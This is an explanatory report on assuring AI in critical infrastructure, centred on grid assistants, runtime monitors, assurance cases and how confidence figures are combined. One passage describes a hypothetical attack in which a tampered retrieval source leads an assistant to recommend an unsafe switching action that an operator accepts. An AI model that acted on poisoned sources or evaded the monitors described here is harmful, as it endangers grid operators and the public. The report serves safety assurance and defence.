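# Combining risk prediction, runtime monitoring, audit and explanation to assure AI in critical infrastructure

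## What assurance of infrastructure AI consists of

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger or disrupt society, such as electricity, water, transport, telecoms and nuclear power. The companies and public bodies that run these systems are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to them, mostly models that learn their behaviour from data. Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an assured system as one that never or very rarely shows a given harmful behaviour, where "rarely" might mean no more than once in a million demands (occasions when the system has to work).

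Testing alone cannot support such a strong claim. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. An operator would therefore need about three million trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. If the system is called on ten times a day, that would take more than 800 years.

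Engineers of conventional critical systems close this gap by understanding the design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its inner workings in enough detail. They propose placing little trust in the AI and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs. Other researchers gather evidence about the AI itself by training and examining it carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two approaches, partly because some guards need their own AI to perceive their surroundings.

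### What AI does in infrastructure now

Forecasting and fault detection are the established uses of AI in infrastructure. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026. According to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*, all of them were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI (models that produce text or images) and 38% agentic AI (models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools). The most mature applications were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management.

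These percentages count trials together with working systems, and trials are slow to become working systems. In the *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) by National Grid Partners, the venture capital arm of the energy company National Grid, 84% of organisations took more than a year to move a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. According to a survey of 250 professionals in India, reported in Down To Earth's *AI adoption in India's power generation sector to rise 65 per cent*, about 35% of generation firms had AI in their core operations.

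Language models are now bringing AI closer to the control room. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that produce forecasts or optimisations to agents that retrieve knowledge about the grid, call external solvers and coordinate whole workflows. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step for transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage networks. It connects AI agents to power-system simulation software and lists traceability and human oversight among the industrial requirements. The system is a testbed for planning studies and is still some way from live operation. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) addresses control-room advice and cites several earlier prototypes of assistants that provide it.

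Direct control has a longer history, although it often involves no AI. Self-healing automation, for instance, locates a fault on the distribution grid, isolates it and restores supply around it. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that only 12% of utilities had fully deployed it. The figure comes from a survey of 141 industry professionals, which an equipment manufacturer commissioned.

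In *Load-Bearing*, a December report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to running the US grid, transport and communications faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

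It is hard for outsiders to establish how widely infrastructure operators use AI. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, 80% of US infrastructure owners and operators are private, so companies hold much of the evidence. New York's Public Service Commission voted in September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general has petitioned for a review. He said that utilities there use AI but that its extent and scope are not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

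### Advice and action

This report uses an invented example throughout. On a hot afternoon, a high-voltage line is carrying 96% of its rated load, and the load is rising. An AI assistant reads the grid measurements and recommends opening one circuit breaker and closing another so that part of the power takes a different route. The operator can accept the advice or do something else. If the operator follows bad advice, the diverted power may overload a second line. Protection equipment will then disconnect that line, and its load will shift to the remaining lines.

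Because the assistant only advises, its errors affect the grid only through what operators do. Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe. If operators catch nine in ten of these, one unsafe action gets through per 10,000 recommendations; if tired operators catch only half, one gets through per 2,000. Testing the assistant alone cannot measure how many the operators catch, so evidence for an advisory system has to include trials with the people who will use it, under realistic time pressure.

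A version that operated the breakers itself would pass every error to the grid unless something stopped it. Evidence for that version has to cover the AI's failure rate, the speed of whatever checks it, and the fallback, meaning the simpler controller, safe state or human decision that takes over when nobody can rely on the AI. Fallback is harder in some sectors than in others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that stops when it fails. A grid has no such easy safe state, because cutting the supply is itself a harm.

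An operator with the final decision can still approve an unsafe action. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of security research from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes how this could happen with a hypothetical grid assistant much like this one. An attacker tampers with a source the assistant retrieves information from, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The paper recommends keeping advisory functions separate from those that operate equipment, which limits the damage, but an operator could still be misled in this way. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of human oversight and matches them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences.

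### The four parts

A **predictive risk model** estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For the grid assistant, it might give a 3% chance that the recommended switching will overload another line within half an hour. Risk here means severity multiplied by frequency, so a 3% chance of a regional blackout is a much greater risk than a 3% chance of a brief overload. The estimate cannot show whether today's grid still resembles the data the model learned from.

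**Runtime monitor.** A monitor checks the running system and raises an alarm when it leaves the conditions under which engineers showed it to be safe. Those conditions fall within the operating domain, the range of conditions the system was designed and approved for. The grid assistant's monitor might raise an alarm when two major lines are out of service at once, if developers tested the assistant with only one out. The absence of an alarm does not show that a recommendation is good, because engineers can only monitor for departures they have thought to define. An alarm also helps only if the operator has time to act on it. If a line will overheat in 12 minutes and the monitor reacts in five seconds, but the operator needs six minutes to understand the alarm and seven to get approval and switch, the line will overheat about a minute before the operator finishes.

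**Audit records** are logs of the inputs, model version, recommendation and operator's response. They provide auditability, which means that someone other than the developer can reconstruct and check what a system did. Auditability is often missing. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Even good records do not establish that the behaviour was safe. Thapa and colleagues make the same point about provenance records, which establish where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it but cannot prove that it will behave safely in operation.

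**Interaction-aware explanation.** An explanation gives the operator or auditor the reasons for a recommendation. The term "interaction-aware explainability" is not settled, and it has two senses that should be distinguished.

"Interaction" can mean an interaction between inputs. Suppose the risk of overload is 1% on an ordinary day, 3% in hot weather, 4% when a neighbouring line is out, and 21% when both conditions hold. If the two effects only added together, the combined risk would be 6%. The other 15 percentage points come from the combination, and an explanation that scored heat and the outage separately would not show this.

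In the other sense, the interaction is between the AI and its operator. The explanation has to fit the operator's decision, for example by naming the limit that the assistant expects the line to exceed and the alternatives still available. Thapa and colleagues similarly say that explanations should help operators decide whether to trust, escalate, override or fall back. In either sense, a clear explanation can accompany a wrong recommendation and may make it more persuasive.

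The four parts do not exhaust what an operator needs. From 226 records, Thapa and colleagues derive five assurance criteria for AI in critical infrastructure:

- detection-to-containment latency, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone or something has contained it
- explainability and interpretability that support operational decisions
- adversarial robustness, against attackers who combine several methods
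- supply-chain risk mitigation, covering models, data and vendors' components
- incident response, including the preservation of evidence and a return to manual operation

Robustness and supply-chain control are separate requirements because the risk model, the monitor and the explanation could all rely on the same corrupted information, as with the tampered source in the hypothetical grid case. The criteria come from a qualitative reading of the literature. Thapa and colleagues offer them for judging whether a security technique would remain useful in service, and say they are not a complete compliance framework. Evidence on failures that spread between systems was limited, with 23 sources.

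Attempts to combine risk prediction, runtime monitoring, audit and explanation are at an early stage. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, observe that existing approaches often treat robustness, explainability or data integrity in isolation. Their own integrated framework is still conceptual. No published framework appears both to combine all four parts and to have been tested in service.

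### Confidence, calibration and ignorance

Confidence is the estimated probability that a stated claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Someone who is 95% confident that the assistant's advice is safe in a given situation has 5% doubt. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims prove true. With good calibration, claims given 90% confidence prove true about 90% of the time.

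To check the grid assistant's risk model, engineers could replay 400 past situations in which it predicted a 5% chance of overload. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 should end in overload. If 60 do, the model understates the risk by a factor of three. But a model that predicted the long-run average overload rate for every situation would also be well calibrated, and it wouldn't help an operator choose between two breakers. The check is also hard to apply to failures that occur once in a million demands, because there are hardly any outcomes to compare with the predictions.

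A probability can also reflect two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation (aleatory uncertainty). Wind cools a power line, for example, and gusts vary from minute to minute however good the model is. The other is lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), as when a substation is being rebuilt and the network has a layout that was not in the model's training data. More data or study can reduce only the second kind. The assistant might display 3% in both situations, even if the first figure is based on thousands of similar afternoons and the second is little more than a guess. Operators would most want advice during cascading failures and crises beyond the AI's training assumptions, but Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI built for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles in those situations.

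### The assurance case

Engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links it to a top claim about the system. They call this a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the grid assistant, the top claim might be that following its switching advice in this control room overloads a line no more than once in 100,000 recommendations.

Subclaims support the claim above them. One might be that the risk model is well calibrated within the operating domain, with the replayed situations as evidence. Another might be that operators reject unsafe advice often enough, with simulator sessions as evidence. A sideclaim gives the conditions under which a step of the argument is valid. In this case, it could be that operators in the simulator were under as much time pressure as in a real emergency. Audit records let a reviewer confirm that the model in those tests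 is the version now in service.

The case then informs the decision to deploy, restrict or block a system. A release gate is a rule for making that decision from the assurance evidence. The law may also require a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market or into service.

### Figures about different things

Suppose the grid company now has one figure from each part.

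| Part | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive risk model | 3% | Chance that this switching action overloads another line within half an hour |
| Runtime monitor | 98% | Share of staged departures from the operating domain that the monitor detected |
| Audit records | 92% | Share of past recommendations that an auditor could fully reconstruct |
| Explanation to the operator | 4.1 out of 5 | Operators' average rating of its usefulness |

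Converting these figures to 0.97, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.82 and multiplying them gives 0.72, which is not a meaningful probability. Only the risk model's figure is a probability of harm, and it applies to a single action. The monitor's 98% is a detection rate from tests and does not measure how often the grid leaves the operating domain or how often a warning leads to a safe outcome. The 92% measures how complete the records are, and the 4.1 is a subjective rating.

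Even when all the figures are probabilities, multiplying them may not be valid, because multiplication assumes independence and one faulty current sensor could cause errors in both the risk model and the monitor. There are rules for combining confidence across an assurance case, but they start from confidence in stated claims. Someone first has to judge which claim the 98% or the 4.1 supports, and how strongly.

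## How Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence in a safety argument

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging assurance cases. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they replaced the method's rules for combining confidence. They offer several rules and tell assessors to choose among them based on how the subclaims relate.

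In Assurance 2.0, confidence is the assessors' judgement of how likely a claim is to be true, which is separate from any probability within the claim. The grid assistant's top claim sets a limit of one overload per 100,000 recommendations. Confidence of 0.9 would mean that the assessors see a 90% chance that the true rate is within that limit.

### Soundness before numbers

Assessors first check the logic of the argument. Each claim has to follow from the subclaims and sideclaim below it, and the evidence has to be good enough for the assessors to accept the lowest claims as true. They then search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why some part of the argument might be wrong. One defeater for the grid assistant might be that the simulator sessions included no night shifts. The developers have to either answer each defeater or show that the risk it poses is negligible and accept it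 as a residual doubt. The number of residual doubts also matters, because ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. The assessors assign probabilities only after these steps.

The order matters because a calculation can hide a broken argument. Suppose a claim depends on all 20 of its subclaims being true, and assessors have 95% confidence in 19 of them and 5% in the last. The average is 90.5%, which looks high. In Assurance 2.0, the assessors would have rejected the last subclaim before calculating confidence, leaving every claim above it unsupported.

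Probabilities therefore have a narrower role. They can show that assessors accept one subclaim less firmly than its neighbours, which a true-or-false check cannot. They also help developers decide how much work to put into a component. The aviation software standard DO-178C, for example, has five levels of rigour and requires less evidence for less critical components. Bloomfield and Rushby require a sound argument at every level but would let developers lower some thresholds for evidence where the risk is smaller.

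### From evidence to a first figure

The calculation works from the bottom of the argument upwards. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the claim about what a test measured from the useful claim, which is about what the result means. In their main example, the measured claim is that the tests exercised a specified share of a program's structure, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault could activate. Assessors estimate the probability that the useful claim is true given the measured one.

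A high probability does not show that the evidence was informative, because the assessors may have been confident before they saw it. They therefore also compare how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false. One measure is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A test that faulty programs pass as often as good ones scores zero, however confident everyone feels afterwards.

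Higher up, many steps have a single subclaim. Suppose assessors have 0.8 confidence in the subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, and discount the inference itself by a factor of 0.95. Confidence in the parent claim is then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. Assessors multiply by confidence in the sideclaim because the parent follows only if the subclaim and the sideclaim are both true. The chance of both is the chance of the sideclaim times the chance of the subclaim given the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the sideclaim will usually make no difference to confidence in the subclaim, so assessors can multiply the two separate figures.

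### Why the earlier rules gave low answers

Steps with several subclaims are harder. Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine the subclaims in two ways, both of which assumed that the parent claim needs all of them to be true. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all are true is the product of their confidences. If they may depend on one another, assessors can add up the doubts instead, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. With n subclaims whose confidences are c₁ to cₙ, this gives

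confidence ≥ max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1))

The sum of doubts is exact when no two subclaims can be false together, and otherwise too pessimistic.

This formula is one of the Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest possible probability of a combination when nobody knows how its parts depend on each other. For two claims with confidences a and b:

- The probability that both are true lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.
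- The probability that at least one is true lies between the larger of a and b and their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater).

Both of the earlier rules give long arguments low scores. With 20 subclaims at 99% confidence each, the product is 82% and the sum of doubts gives 80%. With 100 such subclaims, the figures are 37% and zero. A developer who divided an argument into more steps and justified each one carefully could get a lower score than one who skipped the detail. Bloomfield and Rushby found that calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and depended little on the shape of the argument. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, but they keep both as supplementary checks because a sharp fall in the result can draw attention to a weak subclaim.

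In SRI's *Confidence Measures*, which describes the sum-of-doubts approach, even the earlier figures are meant for comparing arguments, assessing residual risks and keeping track of weak parts, not for deciding whether a system should enter service.

### Diverse evidence for one claim

Suppose testing gives engineers 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90%. The old product rule would multiply these to get 85.5%, so using both methods would leave the engineers less confident than using either one alone.

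Bloomfield and Rushby now start from the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false, which they call concerns. Each has some probability. Testing eliminates some concerns and static analysis eliminates others, so a concern survives only if both methods leave it in place. Confidence in the parent claim is the total probability of the eliminated concerns:

confidence = a + b − overlap

Adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so it has to come off once. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis eliminates the same share of the concerns that testing covers as it does of all concerns. The overlap is then ab, and the formula becomes

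confidence = a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Assessors multiply the doubts. Here 5% × 10% = 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. The logical check still requires both subclaims to be sound. Assessors give credit for a concern that a single method has eliminated only in the confidence calculation.

The result depends on a sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence in that sideclaim, overall confidence is 0.995 × 0.90 = 0.8955, which Bloomfield and Rushby give as 89.5%. They take this to show that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. The figure is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication assigns zero confidence to the case where the sideclaim is false, which has a 10% chance. If a false sideclaim only meant that static analysis repeated what testing had found, confidence in that case would be 95%, and the total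 would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%. The lower figure makes sense if a false sideclaim would invalidate the whole step.

Independence matters most when confidence in each subclaim is low. Two subclaims at 49% each combine to 74% if they are independent, but the true value could be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

The calculation should also account for how confident assessors were before they saw the evidence. If they were 90% confident before the static analysis and still 90% confident afterwards, the analysis added no information. Combining it with the tests should leave them at 95%, but multiplying the doubts would wrongly give 99.5%. Assessors can avoid this mistake by first checking whether each piece of evidence helps distinguish a true claim from a false one.

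### Overlapping, separate and sequential subclaims

When one body of evidence contains another, as when a second test campaign repeats part of the first, the smaller one eliminates no new concerns, so assessors use the higher of the two confidences. The higher confidence is also the Fréchet lower bound for "at least one", so it is a safe choice when nobody can justify assuming independence.

Subclaims can also cover separate situations, such as different hazards. Each one then eliminates concerns only in its own part of the space, and assessors weight it by the share of the total risk that falls there. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. The confidences within these parts are 90%, 95% and 80%:

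0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

This calculation uses the law of total probability. A sideclaim states that the parts do not overlap and together cover every case, and with 99% confidence in that sideclaim, the result is 89.6%. The third part is easy to forget. For example, an argument that considered heatwaves and line outages only separately would omit a heatwave that occurs during a line outage.

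Other subclaims depend on one another in sequence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and remove the system within one. Each step matters only if the previous one has succeeded, so the chain rule of probability applies:

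P(detect) × P(revise, given detection) × P(remove, given both)

Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% gives about 22%. The old product rule uses the same arithmetic, but here it is exact because each figure already assumes that the previous step succeeded.

The table applies every rule to one set of three confidences from Bloomfield and Rushby: 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Result |
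|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Separate situations of equal weight | Average | 0.85 |
| Separate situations of unequal weight (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Weighted sum | 0.86 |
| One body of evidence contains the others | Take the highest | 0.90 |
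| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865 for the weighted sum, but their own weights give 0.86.

### Four confidences for the grid assistant

As an invented illustration, which does not come from Bloomfield and Rushby, suppose that assessors have turned the evidence about the grid assistant into four claims:

- Prediction (0.95): the risk model flags switching actions that would overload another line.
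- Monitor (0.90): the runtime monitor warns the operator before unsafe advice takes effect.
- Audit (0.99): the records show that the version in service is the one engineers tested.
- Explanation (0.80): operators understand the assistant's reasons well enough to reject unsafe advice in time.

The monitor's 0.90 is a judgement made before deployment. Combining the live outputs of several monitors is a separate problem.

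| Structure of the argument | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All four must hold, lowest possible value | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.99 + 0.80 − 3 | 0.64 |
| All four must hold, independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.80 | 0.677 |
| Prediction and monitor are diverse evidence, audit and explanation are sideclaims | (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) × 0.99 × 0.80 | 0.788 |
| All four must hold, highest possible value | Lowest of the four | 0.80 |
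| All four are independent evidence for one claim | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20 | 0.99999 |

The same four inputs can give anything from 36% doubt to 0.001%, a 36,000-fold difference, depending on how they are combined. Errors in the inputs matter far less. If every figure were 0.01 too high, correcting them all would lower the product only from 0.677 to 0.648. How to combine the inputs therefore deserves more of assessors' time than whether the monitor should get 0.90 or 0.91.

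The highest figure in the table is the least defensible because it is valid only if each claim is enough by itself to show that the advice is safe, and the audit claim isn't. If all four claims must hold, confidence cannot exceed 0.80, which is the figure a weakest-link rule gives.

The 0.788 comes from a more plausible structure, in which the risk model and the monitor can each catch an unsafe action. The audit claim ensures that the test evidence applies to this version, and the explanation claim ensures that a warning leads to the right response. But a shared faulty sensor could make the risk model and the monitor fail together. If the monitor checks only for unusual grid conditions, it might also raise no alarm when the risk model is wrong on an ordinary day. If the monitor caught nothing that the risk model missed, assessors should take the higher of the two confidences, which gives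 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.752.

This structure also shows where more work would help. Raising confidence in the risk model from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the total only from 0.788 to 0.791, because the monitor already covers most of the model's failures. Raising confidence in the explanation from 0.80 to 0.90 would increase it to 0.887. Further trials with operators would therefore be a better use of effort than making the model more accurate. Such comparisons depend less on the absolute numbers, but they still require the right structure.

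A confidence figure does not by itself say how dangerous a system is. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that links the two:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk without the assurance that the argument provides. Suppose the grid assistant causes one overload per 100,000 recommendations if the argument is right and one per 1,000 otherwise. With P at 0.788, the overall rate is about one in 4,500, and almost all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Reducing the overall rate to one in 50,000 would require about 99% confidence.

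### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

A Bayesian network can represent more complicated forms of dependence than the simple rules cover. It is a graph in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Assessors give a probability for every node under each combination of values of the nodes that point to it, and software updates the probabilities throughout the network when evidence arrives.

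Bloomfield and Rushby work through a network for software testing, using probabilities they describe as made up. The specification affects both the program and the test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test has passed. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce both a faulty program and an oracle that doesn't detect the fault. In this model, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. A pass raises confidence that the program is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. Requiring a specification that is easy to test cuts the chance of passing an incorrect program to 13%. Assessors would miss these effects if they treated the specification, the oracle and the test results as independent.

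Bayesian networks take more effort, and no procedure can derive one automatically from an assurance case because the case does not record how the subclaims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them for the steps where these dependencies are complex.

Dempster-Shafer theory is designed to represent missing knowledge by letting an assessor assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For the grid assistant, an assessor might assign 0.6 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.3 to "either". Belief in safety is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that the assistant is unsafe, is 0.9. A single probability would have to fall between these values and would not show the gap. The original rule for combining sources assumes that they are independent and corrects for conflict between them.

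Researchers have proposed many alternative combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They also object that these methods try to judge in one calculation whether the argument is sound, whether it survives objections and how strong it is. They argue that ordinary probability is enough once assessors have accepted the evidence and resolved the objections.

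### The dispute over numerical confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby cite two historical cases that show why people disagree about using numbers at all. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials gave different meanings to the phrase "fair chance", a misunderstanding that a number could have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

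The most detailed criticism comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. The researchers reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to variation.

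In one test they applied a Dempster-Shafer technique to an argument covering 21 hazards, and the top claim scored 0.801. They then replaced the good evidence for one hazard with clearly inadequate evidence, which lowered that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05. The top score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still rated as acceptable. Next they grouped 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the top score dropped to 0.079.

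Another test used a Bayesian-network technique whose published example gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe. One input was 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that input to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, even though almost nobody who distrusted the hazard list that much would still believe the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would stop these arguments before any calculation, because no assessor could accept a subclaim with such poor support. They also point out that their formulas treat the completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim. With 90% confidence in the other subclaims, total confidence would be 76.5% if confidence in the list were 85%, and practically zero if nobody trusted the list.

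Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker answer on the grouping of hazards. Averaging one subclaim at 95% with another at 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because arguments usually divide in natural ways and because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Tying the weights to risk is a more direct answer. If the first subclaim covered half the risk, each of its ten parts would cover 5%, and the weighted sum would stay at 72.5%. Somebody would then have to justify the weights as well, and Graydon and Holloway noted that the published examples used equal weights without saying how to choose them.

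Checking soundness first protects the method from the most absurd results, but it also makes the threshold for accepting a claim as true very important. In the grid example, a panel that required 0.90 for every claim would reject the explanation claim and never get to the calculations in the table, while a panel that required 0.75 would go on to calculate 0.788. Bloomfield and Rushby leave such thresholds to the people responsible for each system.

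Graydon and Holloway had a more basic objection, which better formulas cannot answer. They found no trustworthy source for the input figures, and little evidence that any technique's output was accurate. One supporting study used 31 master's students. Another was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, which is evidence about their opinions. Graydon and Holloway also warned that precise-looking figures could attract more trust than they deserve. They proposed three tests:

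- Different people applying a technique to the same argument should reach similar results.
- Different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should receive similar scores.
- Systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents and incidents.

Until a technique had strong evidence of this kind, they saw no justification for using it to decide whether a critical system should enter service. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with derivations and worked examples, but they report no trial of this kind.

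### An attempt on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues, who worked for a governance programme run by Arcadia Impact, tried the older rules on a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The top claim was that deploying the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk, and they concentrated on the part about taking the model offline within seven days.

That part had seven inputs: a judgement about the evidence for each of the three steps, a sideclaim for each, and a sideclaim that the steps would follow one another without delay. The hypothetical values ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying them gave about 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero. To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment of the case, every input would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify figures that high for claims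 about the future, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable system.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible way to obtain the inputs. The Delphi method asks a panel of experts for estimates, shows them a summary of the answers and asks again until they roughly agree. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 assigned roles, and ran up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. They then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the safety case would prove justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%.

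The estimates varied little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times. This shows that the process is consistent, but not that it is accurate. Graydon and Holloway observed that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Success on general forecasting questions is also only indirect evidence about judgements on a particular safety case, where nobody yet knows the right answers.

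Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers were useful for comparing options and deciding which doubts to investigate first, but not trustworthy as absolute figures. They also cite a set of 19 interviews with practitioners, in which 13 people had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

Using the newer rules, Bloomfield and Rushby again got about 22% confidence for the three steps in this fragment, before applying the sideclaim about delays. The steps are uncertain and depend on one another, so confidence in the chain is low whichever method assessors use. To raise confidence in this claim, a developer would have to change the system or the evidence. Barrett and colleagues mention two possible sources for detecting new attacks, online criminal forums and threat reports shared between companies. If each source gave 48% confidence and they failed independently,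 confidence in detection would rise to 73% and confidence in the three steps to about 33%. The developer could also make a weaker claim, for instance that the probability of losses above a stated amount is below a stated limit, and might be able to support it with more confidence.

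## How the CoCo framework combines runtime monitors

Assurance 2.0 gives a confidence figure before a system enters service, and the figure changes only when someone revises the argument. But conditions on a power grid can change within minutes. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes CoCo (confidence composition), a method that recalculates confidence while a system runs.

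CoCo begins with formal verification, in which software works out every state that a mathematical model of the system could reach and proves that none of them is unsafe. Researchers can now do this for some systems controlled by a neural network. But the proof applies to the real system only while certain assumptions hold, for example that the sensors are accurate to within a stated error. Repeating the proof during operation usually takes too much computation.

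Often there is no direct way to check whether an assumption holds. For example, a vehicle can measure its distance from an obstacle, but it has no access to the true distance to check the measurement against. CoCo therefore estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines these probabilities into a single estimate for the whole guarantee.

A monitor can check only the assumptions that somebody has written down, and published proofs often leave some out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling and verifying physical systems. More than half of the labels it assigns to these assumptions concern the model, and only 8.5% concern sensing or perception. Researchers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. Some assumptions also cannot be observed during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled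 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deriving monitors from the verification work itself, but only for selected properties.

### Joining the assumptions in a formula

Engineers first verify the system and write down how its safety depends on the assumptions. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from 2021, use the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof that it will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle depends on a number of assumptions, including these six:

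- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded.
- A2: it moves as the model predicts.
- A3: its measured distance from an obstacle is within a stated error.
- A4: its measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline are within stated errors.
- A5: the obstacle detector has not missed an obstacle.
- A6: the detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there.

Requiring all six at once would make confidence lower than it should be, because some are irrelevant at any given moment. When the detector reports an obstacle, it has not missed it, so A5 doesn't matter. When it reports none, A3 and A6 don't matter. Of these six, the guarantee therefore requires

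(no obstacle detected and A1, A2, A4, A5) or (obstacle detected and A1, A2, A3, A4, A6)

The formula printed in the position paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it.

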